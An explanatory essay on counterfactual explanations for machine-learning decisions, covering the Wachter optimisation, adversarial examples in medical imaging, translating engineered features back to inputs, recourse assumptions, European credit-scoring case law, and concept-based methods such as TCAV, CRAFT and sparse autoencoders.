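# Counterfactual explanations in human-comprehensible features and learned concepts

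## What a counterfactual explanation says and why its terms matter

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a small change to a case that would have led a model to a different, specified output. The model can be anything that turns a description of a case into a score or a label, such as a credit-scoring system or an image classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements for automated decisions. In its standard example, a bank customer learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal of a loan and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. The statements are intended for the person affected by the decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better one next time, and can do so without knowing how the model works inside.

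Philosophers call a sentence such as "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" a counterfactual conditional. On the account that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970, it is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces counterfactual explanations in machine learning back to this account, and notes that Lewis himself admitted that its weakness was the underspecified idea of closeness. The machine-learning version has the same weakness.

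Suppose a dermatologist runs a photograph of a mole through a neural network and gets the label "malignant". The network converts the photograph into a long list of numbers, and one accurate explanation might be that the label would have been "benign" if the 812th number had been 0.3 instead of 1.1. The doctor can't use that. A more useful explanation would be "Without the dark irregular border, the label would have been benign", because she can look at the border, judge whether it is a good reason, and overrule the network if the dark rim turns out to be a shadow. Both explanations have the same form and both may be true of the network, so only their terms make one more useful than the other. Real classifiers are also hard to explain in useful terms. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington news article, Alex DeGrave, who led an audit of melanoma classifiers,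 said that nobody has a good understanding of which image features influence the classifiers' predictions.

### The search for the nearest different case

To compute an explanation, Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, written as a list of numbers, and y′ is the desired output. The model is f, and its weights stay fixed. The squared term is zero when the model outputs exactly y′ for the changed case x′, and it grows as the output moves away from y′. The term d(x, x′) measures how far the changed case is from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. If λ is small, the best solution leaves the case almost unchanged and misses the target, so one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Training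 a network is a similar process, except that it adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed, so any optimiser that can train the network will usually work for this search too. Runs from different random starting points can end at different values of x′, which gives several explanations of a single decision.

How good the explanation is depends mostly on d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies from person to person, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is £10,000 for income and 1 for the number of open loans. An extra £15,000 of income then counts as 1.5, and paying off one loan counts as 1. If either change would reverse the bank's decision, the formula selects paying off the loan. Adding up absolute changes also favours solutions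 that alter only a few features, which people find easier to understand.

Their own experiment with law students shows how much this choice matters. A small network predicted first-year grades from the students' earlier grade-point average, their score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. For one black student the prediction was well below average, and the researchers asked what would have raised it to the average.

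- With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade-point average of 3.5 instead of 3.3, a nearly unchanged test score, and a race of −0.3.
- When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the same distance gave a white student with a grade-point average of 5.3.
- With the weighted absolute distance and the same restriction on race, the average stayed at 3.3, the test score rose from 28 to 33.5, and race again changed to white.

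These three explanations of one prediction by one network all show that the network's output depends on race, though only the last would make sense in a letter to the student. However, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies.

### Why the nearest image explains nothing

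The same formula can be applied to a photograph as well as to grades or incomes, with each pixel value as an entry in x. The result is usually an adversarial example, an input that closely resembles a real one but that the model misclassifies.

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, showed how close such inputs lie in the case of moles. They adapted a standard image network, ResNet-50, to separate malignant from benign moles in skin photographs, and it classified 87.6% of the test images correctly. Then they altered each image in small steps, in whatever direction increased the network's error, under a tight limit on how far any one pixel value could move. Accuracy fell to 0%, the network's average confidence rose to 100%, and the altered photographs looked unchanged to the eye. Their attack only keeps the altered image within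 the limit, whereas the formula looks for the nearest image with the other label. But if one such image lies within an invisible distance of the original, the nearest one, measured in the same way, is at least as close. The formula would therefore tell the doctor that the mole would have counted as benign if thousands of pixels had each been very slightly different, which is true but doesn't help her.

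Freiesleben offers a reason why this happens with photographs and much less with loan applications. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and within that part the classes lie far apart. A search for a nearby input with a different label therefore tends to stop at a point unlike anything in the training data, where the network has to extrapolate and its label is unreliable. A loan application has only a handful of entries, with fairly simple dependencies between them. Searches that use the usual distance measures change only a few entries at a time, and researchers often add constraints that keep x′ near the data.

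### What separates an explanation from an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. So the same procedure produces both the helpful sentence about income and the useless one about pixels, and the difference must come from something else.

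Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons why adversarial examples fail as explanations. Work on adversarial examples used the wrong distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and the altered images fell slightly outside the space of real images, so they did not come from a "possible world". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) rejects both. Against the first, it cites attacks that change a single pixel. Such a change is as sparse as possible and visible to a viewer, yet it explains nothing. Against the second, it points out that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world. In Browne and Swift's view, the remaining difference is the meaning of what changed. Income, grades and body-mass index mean something to the person who asks for the explanation, while the redness of one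 pixel does not. The optimiser does not take this difference into account, because it treats all of them as entries in a list.

The one-pixel attacks show that sparsity is not enough, but they do not rule out every possible distance. For example, d could treat two photographs as close when a dermatologist would describe them in the same words. Freiesleben leaves it as an empirical question whether the right distance would yield fewer adversarial examples. But a distance of that kind would need borders, colours and textures built into it, so the meaning would come from d. Using such a distance therefore seems to be one way of doing what Browne and Swift ask for, rather than an alternative to it.

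The plausibility view has more evidence behind it than they allow. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that simple detectors could tell attacked medical images from normal ones with a score above 98%, where guessing would score 50%. Attacked images seem to differ systematically from normal ones, even when people can't see the difference. Still, plausibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a counterfactual to be a good explanation. A student whose race is −0.3 could not exist, but the reader still learns something important about the network from that counterfactual. Two photographs of the same mole, taken a second apart, might differ only in sensor noise and get different labels. Both images are plausible, but the difference between them gives the doctor no reason for the different labels.

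Freiesleben objects on different grounds, arguing that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right would have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks a lot like a given 3, but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same kind of object. He also does not think that meaningful features distinguish the two, since attacks also exist on tables of ordinary facts. His example is a loan applicant who gets her loan by reporting two more pets than she has.

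This seems right as a definition of "adversarial example", but it doesn't answer the question that matters to the doctor. "With two more pets you would have got the loan" could be used to trick the bank, but it is also an excellent explanation because it exposes the model's absurd dependence on pets. Misclassification is also hard to test for in many decisions. Browne and Swift observe that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets credit, no independent fact could show the decision to be wrong. Their main claim therefore holds only in a modest form, which is that a change must mean something to the reader before it can explain anything, though that may not be enough.

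### Features, activations and concepts

This work involves four kinds of quantity that are often confused. An *input feature* describes the case as it reaches the system, like an applicant's income or the red value of one pixel. A *model feature* is any quantity the model computes with, whether or not a person can interpret it, such as income rescaled to a mean of zero or the output of one internal unit. An *activation*, also called an internal representation, is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for one input. For example, the last layer before the output in ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per photograph. A *concept* is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "irregular border". The loan example looks easy because income is both an input feature and a concept. In a photograph, no single pixel value corresponds to a border, which can only be identified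 by combining many pixels.

Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, gives the example of a network that labels a picture "cow". One wants to know whether the label depended on the animal's body shape or the grassland behind it, but both are spread over thousands of pixels. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe an older experiment on the same problem, which used pictures containing both an object and a written caption. One network relied on the object and another on the caption, and 50 people had to work out which was which. When they saw maps of the important pixels, 52% got it right, about what guessing would give. When they saw scores for the concepts, they were almost always right. The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of concepts, because the experimenters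 already knew which two concepts to score, and people studying a real melanoma classifier would not.

To explain an existing network in terms of concepts, researchers have to connect those concepts to the network's activations. They usually do this with a *concept vector*, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept and can be computed from examples with and without it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many, and those units serve as candidate concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* has the link built in, since it first predicts named concepts and then predicts its output from them alone. Browne and Swift sketched what a successful link would allow. In their example, a network labels a picture "building", and the explanation is that a hidden unit that generally responds to hubcaps had an activation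 of 0.32, whereas at 0.87 the label would have been "car". They called the example contrived, and in 2020 units with such a clear meaning seemed to be the exception. Other researchers had found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Pictures, words, or both

There are two ways to solve the problem with pixels. One is to change the input in a way that people can see. A generative model that has learned what real photographs look like alters a photograph so that its label changes, and the doctor compares the two versions. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* describes such a method for photographs of the back of the eye. It uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, and steers it with classifiers made robust to adversarial changes. The method adds the lesions of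 a disease to a photograph of a healthy eye while leaving the blood vessels and optic disc unchanged, and specialists judged the results realistic.

The other way is to state the change in terms of concepts learned from the activations, which is called a *concept counterfactual*. Yeh and colleagues ask which concepts to alter in order to change the outcome. Both options are incomplete. With a pair of pictures, the viewer has to spot the difference and may settle on the wrong detail. A phrase like "less irregular border" names the difference but leaves out how much less irregular the border is and whether the vector behind the phrase tracks borders at all.

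Many methods therefore do both. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a generative model to produce altered skin images and asked physicians to describe the differences in medical terms. Other methods start with a change in concepts and turn it back into an edited input, a step called *rendering*. Researchers can also change the activations directly while the model runs instead of editing the input, which is called an *activation edit* or steering. This shows how the output responds, but not whether any real photograph would change the activations that way. Attractive images are also weak evidence that an explanation is useful. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) derives "what if" images from the classifier alone, and leaves to future work whether clinicians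 find them helpful for auditing a model.

### Steps and standards

The task has five steps: choosing the terms, finding the matching concepts in the model, searching for a small change in them, rendering that change as something a person can inspect, and testing the result. A mistake in an early step carries through the later ones unnoticed. For example, if the list of concepts leaves out the one the network relies on, the search will still return the best answer available from the others.

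The literature has many standards for testing counterfactual explanations. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a 2026 medical review, recommends physiological plausibility, proximity, sparsity, feasibility and fidelity to the original model. Three standards matter most here.

A counterfactual explanation is *valid* if the changed input makes the original model give the stated output. An explanation can fail this test even when an edit to the activations flips the label, because the photograph rendered from the edited activations may not flip it when run through the network.

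A counterfactual is *plausible* if the changed case could occur in the world. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, draw two routes from a rejected case to an accepted one. The shorter route leaves the region where the training data lie, and the longer one stays inside it. Both end points are valid, and they favour the longer route by adding a term to the formula that penalises leaving the data. For images, other classifiers can help to check the result. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that three independent classifiers responded to altered tissue images in the intended direction. This is encouraging but not decisive, because adversarial changes can also carry over between models. In the experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, alterations computed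 on a separately trained network of the same design still cut the mole classifier's accuracy to 37.9%.

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what the model's output depends on. A natural measure of this is the *causal concept effect*, the change in the output when one concept changes and everything it doesn't cause stays fixed.

These standards can conflict. Suppose the mole network responds only to darkness, and that in its training photographs dark moles nearly always have irregular borders. A generator that must produce plausible images will lighten the mole and smooth its border together. The label flips and the image looks real, but the doctor, comparing it with the original, may well wrongly conclude that the border was the reason. Freiesleben warns of this when he insists that a counterfactual be the *closest* case with a different output, because in a case slightly further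 off, a change that made no difference can be mistaken for a cause. Lightening the mole without changing its border would isolate the true cause. However, the training photographs include hardly any pale moles with irregular borders, so the network's label for one may be no more trustworthy than its label for an adversarial example.

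## Choosing the terms and translating engineered features into them

Anyone building a counterfactual explanation has to decide what kind of quantity it will mention. This could be an original input, such as an applicant's income, or a concept, such as "irregular border". It could also be an engineered feature, such as a rescaled income or the average of many heart readings, which developers compute from the inputs to help the model learn. The choice depends on who will read the explanation, what they can observe or change, and whether a single input means anything on its own.

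### Readers and what they can use

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from their work in five fields that models are only as interpretable as their features. In one field, child welfare, a model gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was a simple linear one, and people had chosen its 400-odd features by hand and labelled them in ordinary words. Even so, most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features. They had trouble with labels like "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk, and remarked, "which I can't imagine is protective".

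Better wording would fix the label but not the problem with the birth dates. If missing birth dates do affect the model's output, leaving them out of the explanation makes it easier to accept but less faithful.

Different readers also need different terms. Zytek and colleagues distinguish developers and theorists, who want to see the features as the model uses them, from decision makers and the people affected, who rarely know machine learning and care more about the world than about the model. A developer may prefer standardised income because the model multiplies it by a weight, while an applicant needs to see income as an amount of money. People without technical training also differ in how abstract they want the terms to be. Teachers of online courses found it useful to see video hours and homework attempts combined into "participation", but security analysts preferred raw network logs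 to summary counts because they had to check which internet domains a suspect machine had contacted. There is little evidence for any general rule about which terms to use. Of the 106 papers on interpretable features that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, 30 offered some definition or measure of interpretability and only one measured it directly in a user study.

What readers can do with a term matters as much as whether they understand it. The dermatologist only needs to see the mole's border. A loan applicant needs inputs he can check against his own records if he suspects an error, and inputs he can change if he wants a loan next year. Zytek and colleagues leave "actionable" off their list of properties and reserve it for separate discussion, so a feature can have every property on the list and still be useless as advice.

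Whether a single input means anything to a person depends mostly on the type of data. In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) study how to translate the data a model uses into units that people understand. The columns of a table often need no translation, but pixels do, and explanation software usually groups them into segments that it can switch on or off. Sokol and Flach stress that this choice of units also defines the question that the explanation answers. Deleting part of a photograph is harder than deleting a word from a sentence, because an image network needs a value for every pixel, so the deleted pixels must be replaced with other values.

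In one of their examples, a network labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability fell to 15% when they covered the segments in black, but only to 78% when they filled each segment with its own average colour. So whether the network would have recognised the dog "without the rest of the picture" depends on how the rest is covered. Segments drawn along visible edges also may not match anything a person would name, which is one reason to look for concepts inside the network instead.

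### Reversing scaling, category codes and principal components

Even with tabular data, a model rarely receives features in a form its subjects would recognise. Developers usually standardise numbers first, so that features with large numerical ranges don't dominate the others. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, an input x becomes z = (x − μ)/σ, and x = μ + σz recovers the original value. Both μ and σ must be the values the developers used in training, not those of this year's applicants. Square roots and logarithms are just as easy to undo. Zytek and colleagues recommend showing the original units unless the explanation is meant to show how a person compares with others.

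Categories need different treatment, since most models accept only numbers. *One-hot coding* gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. With columns for renting, owning and living with family, a tenant becomes (1, 0, 0). The column holding the 1 identifies the category when translating back. A search that treats the columns as ordinary numbers may return (0.6, 0.5, 0), which matches no housing category, much like the race of −0.3 in the law school experiment. Rounding this to "rents" gives a real category, but the model approved the unrounded case, so it has to be run again on the rounded one. Allowing the search only to swap one category for another is safer. Each swap should count as a single change, because moving from renting to owning changes one fact about the person even though it alters two columns.

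*Principal component analysis* replaces correlated inputs with weighted sums of them, called components. The first captures as much of the variation in the data as one such sum can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Zytek and colleagues consider such features unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the underlying inputs. The components p are a rotation of the standardised inputs z, p = Wz, where the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. If the developers keep every component, Wᵀp recovers z exactly, and undoing the scaling gives the original inputs.

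### One loan decision in different terms

Take an invented bank. Among its past applicants, income has a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The debt ratio, which is the share of income that goes on debt payments, has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Let z1 and z2 be the standardised values. Applicants with higher incomes tend to have lower debt ratios, so the two principal components are

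p1 = (z1 − z2)/√2 and p2 = (z1 + z2)/√2

The model approves an application when p1 is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and a debt ratio of 0.50 has z1 = −0.5 and z2 = 1. This gives p1 = −1.06, so the bank turns him down.

In the model's terms, the explanation is a single change, that p1 would have had to be 0. Translating this into the inputs means keeping p2 at its present value of 0.35 and undoing the rotation with z1 = (p1 + p2)/√2 and z2 = (p2 − p1)/√2. This makes z1 and z2 both 0.25, which corresponds to an income of 32,500 and a ratio of 0.425, so changing one model feature changes two inputs. A search limited to one input gives an income of 40,000 or a ratio of 0.35, and either change alters both p1 and p2.

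All three answers treat the debt ratio as independent of income, but it is the applicant's yearly debt payments, 12,500, divided by his income. If he earns more and his payments stay the same, the ratio falls, and an income of about 30,700 is enough.

| What changes | Income | Debt ratio | Implied debt payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (refused) | 25,000 | 0.50 | 12,500 |
| p1 only | 32,500 | 0.425 | about 13,800 |
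| Income only | 40,000 | 0.50 | 20,000 |
| Ratio only | 25,000 | 0.35 | 8,750 |
| Income, with payments fixed | about 30,700 | about 0.407 | 12,500 |

The "income only" answer is odd because, as the last column shows, the applicant would have to take on another 7,500 a year in debt payments to reach an income of 40,000 with an unchanged ratio. The answer is correct about the model, which would approve that case, but it is badly misleading as advice. He might give up on a target of 40,000 when a rise of 5,700 would be enough.

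The distance measure doesn't help to choose between these answers. The absolute changes, in standard deviations, add up to 1.5 in all four approved cases, because approval needs z1 − z2 to rise by 1.5 and each case achieves this with no unnecessary change. Squared distance favours the "p1 only" answer, which no applicant would think of as a single change. "Only one feature changed" therefore means little until one knows which list of features the writer is using. Even then, the advice depends on which other inputs change when one does.

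### What no inverse can recover

Developers often use principal components to shorten a long list of inputs, keeping the first few components and discarding the rest. Suppose the bank had kept p1 and discarded p2. Every approved case in the table has p1 = 0, as do infinitely many others, so the bank can't tell them apart from p1 alone. The standard inverse sets p2 to its average, 0. It therefore returns the wrong starting values for this applicant, an income of 22,500 and a ratio of 0.475. It also returns the average applicant, with 30,000 and 0.40, as the nearest approved case. The bank can avoid this by computing p2 from the applicant's original file.

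Sorting numbers into ranges also loses information. Suppose the ranges are below 40, 40 to 80, and 80 or more, and a person has the value 70. Many explanation methods then record only a 1 for values in the same range as this person's and a 0 for all others. A 0 could mean either "below 40" or "80 or more", so a counterfactual that changes the 1 to a 0 would not tell the person whether to go up or down. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives an example in which the merged ranges belong to different classes, so the encoding removes the boundary that the explanation is about. To get back to a number, software has to pick one of the merged ranges at random and then draw a value from it, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision.

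Averages and filled-in values both hide information about the underlying data. Many different pulse recordings can have the same mean, and the clinicians who worked with Zytek and colleagues often found the recording more useful. When developers replace a missing value with a typical one, the replacement looks like a real measurement. Satellite operators in another of the team's projects asked for such values to be labeled. Without a label, an applicant could receive advice to raise an "income" that he never reported.

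Most of these losses matter only when working backwards from the model's features, because each step forwards gives a single answer. It is therefore usually better to search among the original inputs, for example by proposing a new income, recomputing the ratio, standardising, rotating and running the model. For tables, Sokol and Flach likewise suggest sampling cases in their original form and recording which transformed case belongs to each. This search is harder because a feature divided into ranges gives an optimiser no slope to follow, and it is impossible if the original recording no longer exists.

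### Hidden assumptions about the applicant's life

An explanation translated into pounds and percentages still may not be good advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine counterfactual explanations and the short lists of reasons that American lenders must give people they refuse. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that either will be useful.

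One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. In their example, a lender looks at income and length of employment. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have been enough may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and be refused again. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise gains on both features and needs a smaller raise than the explanation stated. The falling debt ratio in the loan example is also a helpful link between features. The job change is worse because the applicant may not know that length of employment counts, since a short explanation leaves out the features she should *not* change.

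Another assumption is that the training data can show how to compare changes in different features. One lender's data might make 5,000 of income equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor's data might make 10,000 equivalent to the same year. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person. Neither rate reflects the money, effort or time the person would need to make the changes, which vary between people.

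Explanations also tend to ignore how the changes they suggest affect other parts of a person's life. Staying in a job to improve the chance of getting a loan may mean giving up better health insurance at another employer. A raise improves much more than access to credit, so it may be worth pursuing even if the formula ranks it last.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable over time, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may make the recommended change and then face a different rule. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. A model is monotonic in a feature if moving the feature in the recommended direction never worsens the outcome. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so an applicant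 who overshoots is worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, so there can be more than two outcomes. An explanation of how to get a high-interest loan may not show how to get a low-interest one, and the lender can choose which to explain.

### Constraints, causes and choice

Researchers have answered some of these objections by restricting the search. *Actionability constraints* freeze inputs that nobody can change, such as place of birth, and let others, such as age, move in only one direction. They can also assign a penalty to each change. This removes impossible advice, but it can also hide that a refusal depended largely on race, and Barocas and colleagues warn that the applicant may then believe he controlled the outcome. The constraints suit someone who wants a loan next time, but a regulator, or an applicant who suspects discrimination, needs the search without them.

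*Causal recourse* accounts for the links between inputs. It searches over actions rather than feature values, and uses a causal model to work out what else each action would change. In the last row of the loan table, for example, the applicant earns more while paying the same amount on debts, so the ratio falls. That link is certain because it follows from the definition of the ratio, but most links are less certain. A lender would need evidence from outside the credit model to predict how a longer working week would affect an applicant's health and, through it, his income. If the causal model is wrong, the advice will be too. I still expect even a crude causal model to work better than the usual assumption that nothing else changes.

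A different approach leaves the choice to the applicant. The lender can offer several varied counterfactuals, provide a tool for trying out changes, or ask which changes the applicant rules out. Barocas and colleagues see two problems with this. First, to tailor advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, a serious intrusion on his privacy for an explanation meant to serve his autonomy. Second, many counterfactuals together reveal the model. In the loan example, the "income only" and "ratio only" answers are two points on the approval boundary, and anyone who knows that the boundary is straight can draw the rest of it. Barocas and colleagues therefore want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

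### What European law requires

The leading judgment on the form of such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her information suggesting her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to hand over, among other things, its formula and the value it had assigned her for each factor.

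The judges held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Sending only a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Viennese court may find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but companies have no general duty to provide such counterfactuals.

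On this reading, a bank could not satisfy the law by telling the loan applicant that p1 should have been 0. A single counterfactual in plain terms might also fall short. The Court requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the company used, and "a debt ratio of 0.35 would have been enough" doesn't show that the bank also looked at income. The main purpose of the right is to let people state their view and contest the decision, so an explanation limited to things they can change seems poorly suited to it. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law cannot rule out access in such cases as a general principle.

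Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), notified the trade association for financial service providers of the judgment within two weeks. German courts have since required more information than a counterfactual contains. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not prevent this (LG Bayreuth, 2025). PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports a similar decision by the administrative court in Wiesbaden that November. The case concerned a consumer with a score of 85.96% whose loan application had failed, and the court found the generic explanation given by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, inadequate.

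German case law is not uniform, however. One ruling in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), denies any right to the scoring logic when the decision is not automated within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. The right is therefore open to dispute when a human formally makes the final decision. Another ruling in the database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), treats a score's parameters and weights as trade secrets that the agency may withhold.

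According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in June 2026 that the macroeconomic statistics a credit agency feeds into its algorithm are not, on their own, personal data, and overturned a finding that the agency had to disclose them. If the same reasoning covers figures like the mean income in the loan example, an applicant could learn that 40,000 would have been enough and still be unable to check the calculation.

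## Finding concepts in a model's internal representations

The bank could turn p1 back into an income and a debt ratio because its developers had written down every step that produced p1. No such record exists for the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of ResNet-50. Training produced them, so researchers have to infer from examples which of them, if any, relate to an irregular border. Most methods assume that the network represents a concept as a direction, and that the more of the concept an input contains, the further its activation lies along that direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call this the linear representation hypothesis. The main evidence for it is that simple linear classifiers work well when trained on activations, though the hypothesis may not hold for every concept.

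### Concept vectors from labelled examples

An analyst who already knows which concept to look for needs only labelled examples to find a direction for it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with stripes and zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier on these activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The network itself doesn't change, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of its labels. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images of a concept, found with a search engine.

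This vector shows where striped things lie in activation space, but not whether the label "zebra" depends on stripes. To measure that, Kim and colleagues calculate how the zebra score responds to a tiny step along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation that photograph x produces, and h is the rest of the network, which turns an activation into a raw score for "zebra". A positive S(x) means slightly more of the concept would raise the raw score. The *TCAV score* (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x). If S(x) is positive for 90 zebra photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. In two widely used image networks, some results matched common sense, such as that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

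The TCAV score uses only the signs of the derivatives, so a concept that barely affects the model's output for any zebra photograph can still score 1. The derivative also describes an infinitely small step, whereas a counterfactual requires a step large enough to change the label. RCAV, a later variant that Doumanoglou and colleagues use, is closer to a counterfactual explanation because it moves the activation by a fixed amount and measures the change in class probability.

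Even a meaningless set of photographs yields a vector, because a classifier can nearly always find some boundary between two small groups. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and compute a TCAV score for each run. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. For example, in the last layer before the output, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. A meaningless set tends to produce a mixture of zeros and ones, while a meaningful set produces the same score in nearly every run.

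The vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, will overlap. To find out which one matters, the analyst can train the classifier to distinguish photographs of brown hair from photographs of black hair, instead of from random photographs.

The method takes little computing. Each photograph needs one pass through the network, each classifier is small, and each S(x) needs one gradient. Collecting the examples takes the most work, and the method can't find a concept that nobody thought to collect examples of.

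### Clustering segments and factorising activations

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations, 2019) was an early attempt to do without a list of concepts. It cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, enlarges the segments and runs them through the network. It then clusters the activations to group segments that the network represents in similar ways, such as wheels or patches of asphalt. Each cluster serves as a set of examples and gets a TCAV score, just as a set chosen by a person would. This requires one extra pass through the network per segment. However, an enlarged segment on a plain background looks unlike any training photograph, so its activation may be unreliable.

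CRAFT, from 2023, replaced clustering with factorisation. It runs many crops from images of one class through the network and stacks the activations into a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UV

Each row of V is a candidate concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each candidate a crop contains. Because U and V have no negative entries, the method builds each activation by adding parts that cannot cancel each other. The user chooses the number of candidates. If a candidate mixes two things, the user can repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to split it.

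Doumanoglou and colleagues could not apply this kind of factorisation to EfficientNet, an image network, because its activations can be negative. They also tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on scene recognition, and measured how often a detector was right when it reported the concept it was named after. The average was 62% for factorisation, 26% for principal components and about 82% for their own method. On another network, VGG16, factorisation did as well as their method. These figures come from runs across all classes at once, so they don't measure how well CRAFT works when applied one class at a time, as its users would apply it.

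### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work on discovery uses sparse autoencoders instead. An SAE has two parts, which *BehaviorBox* (2025), a study that uses one to compare language models, writes in the standard form. The encoder turns an activation a into a longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation â:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit is either off or on to some positive degree. Each unit has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction the unit contributes to the activation when it is on. Training adjusts both matrices to make this sum small over a large collection of activations:

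‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that this keeps the encoder from producing tidy labels that don't preserve the activation. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds an amount proportional to the value of each active unit. Developers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_dec. Some SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest units for each input.

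An SAE usually has many more units than the layer has numbers, because a network may use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has numbers. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. With so many units, the SAE could rebuild the same activation in countless ways, and the penalty determines which one it uses.

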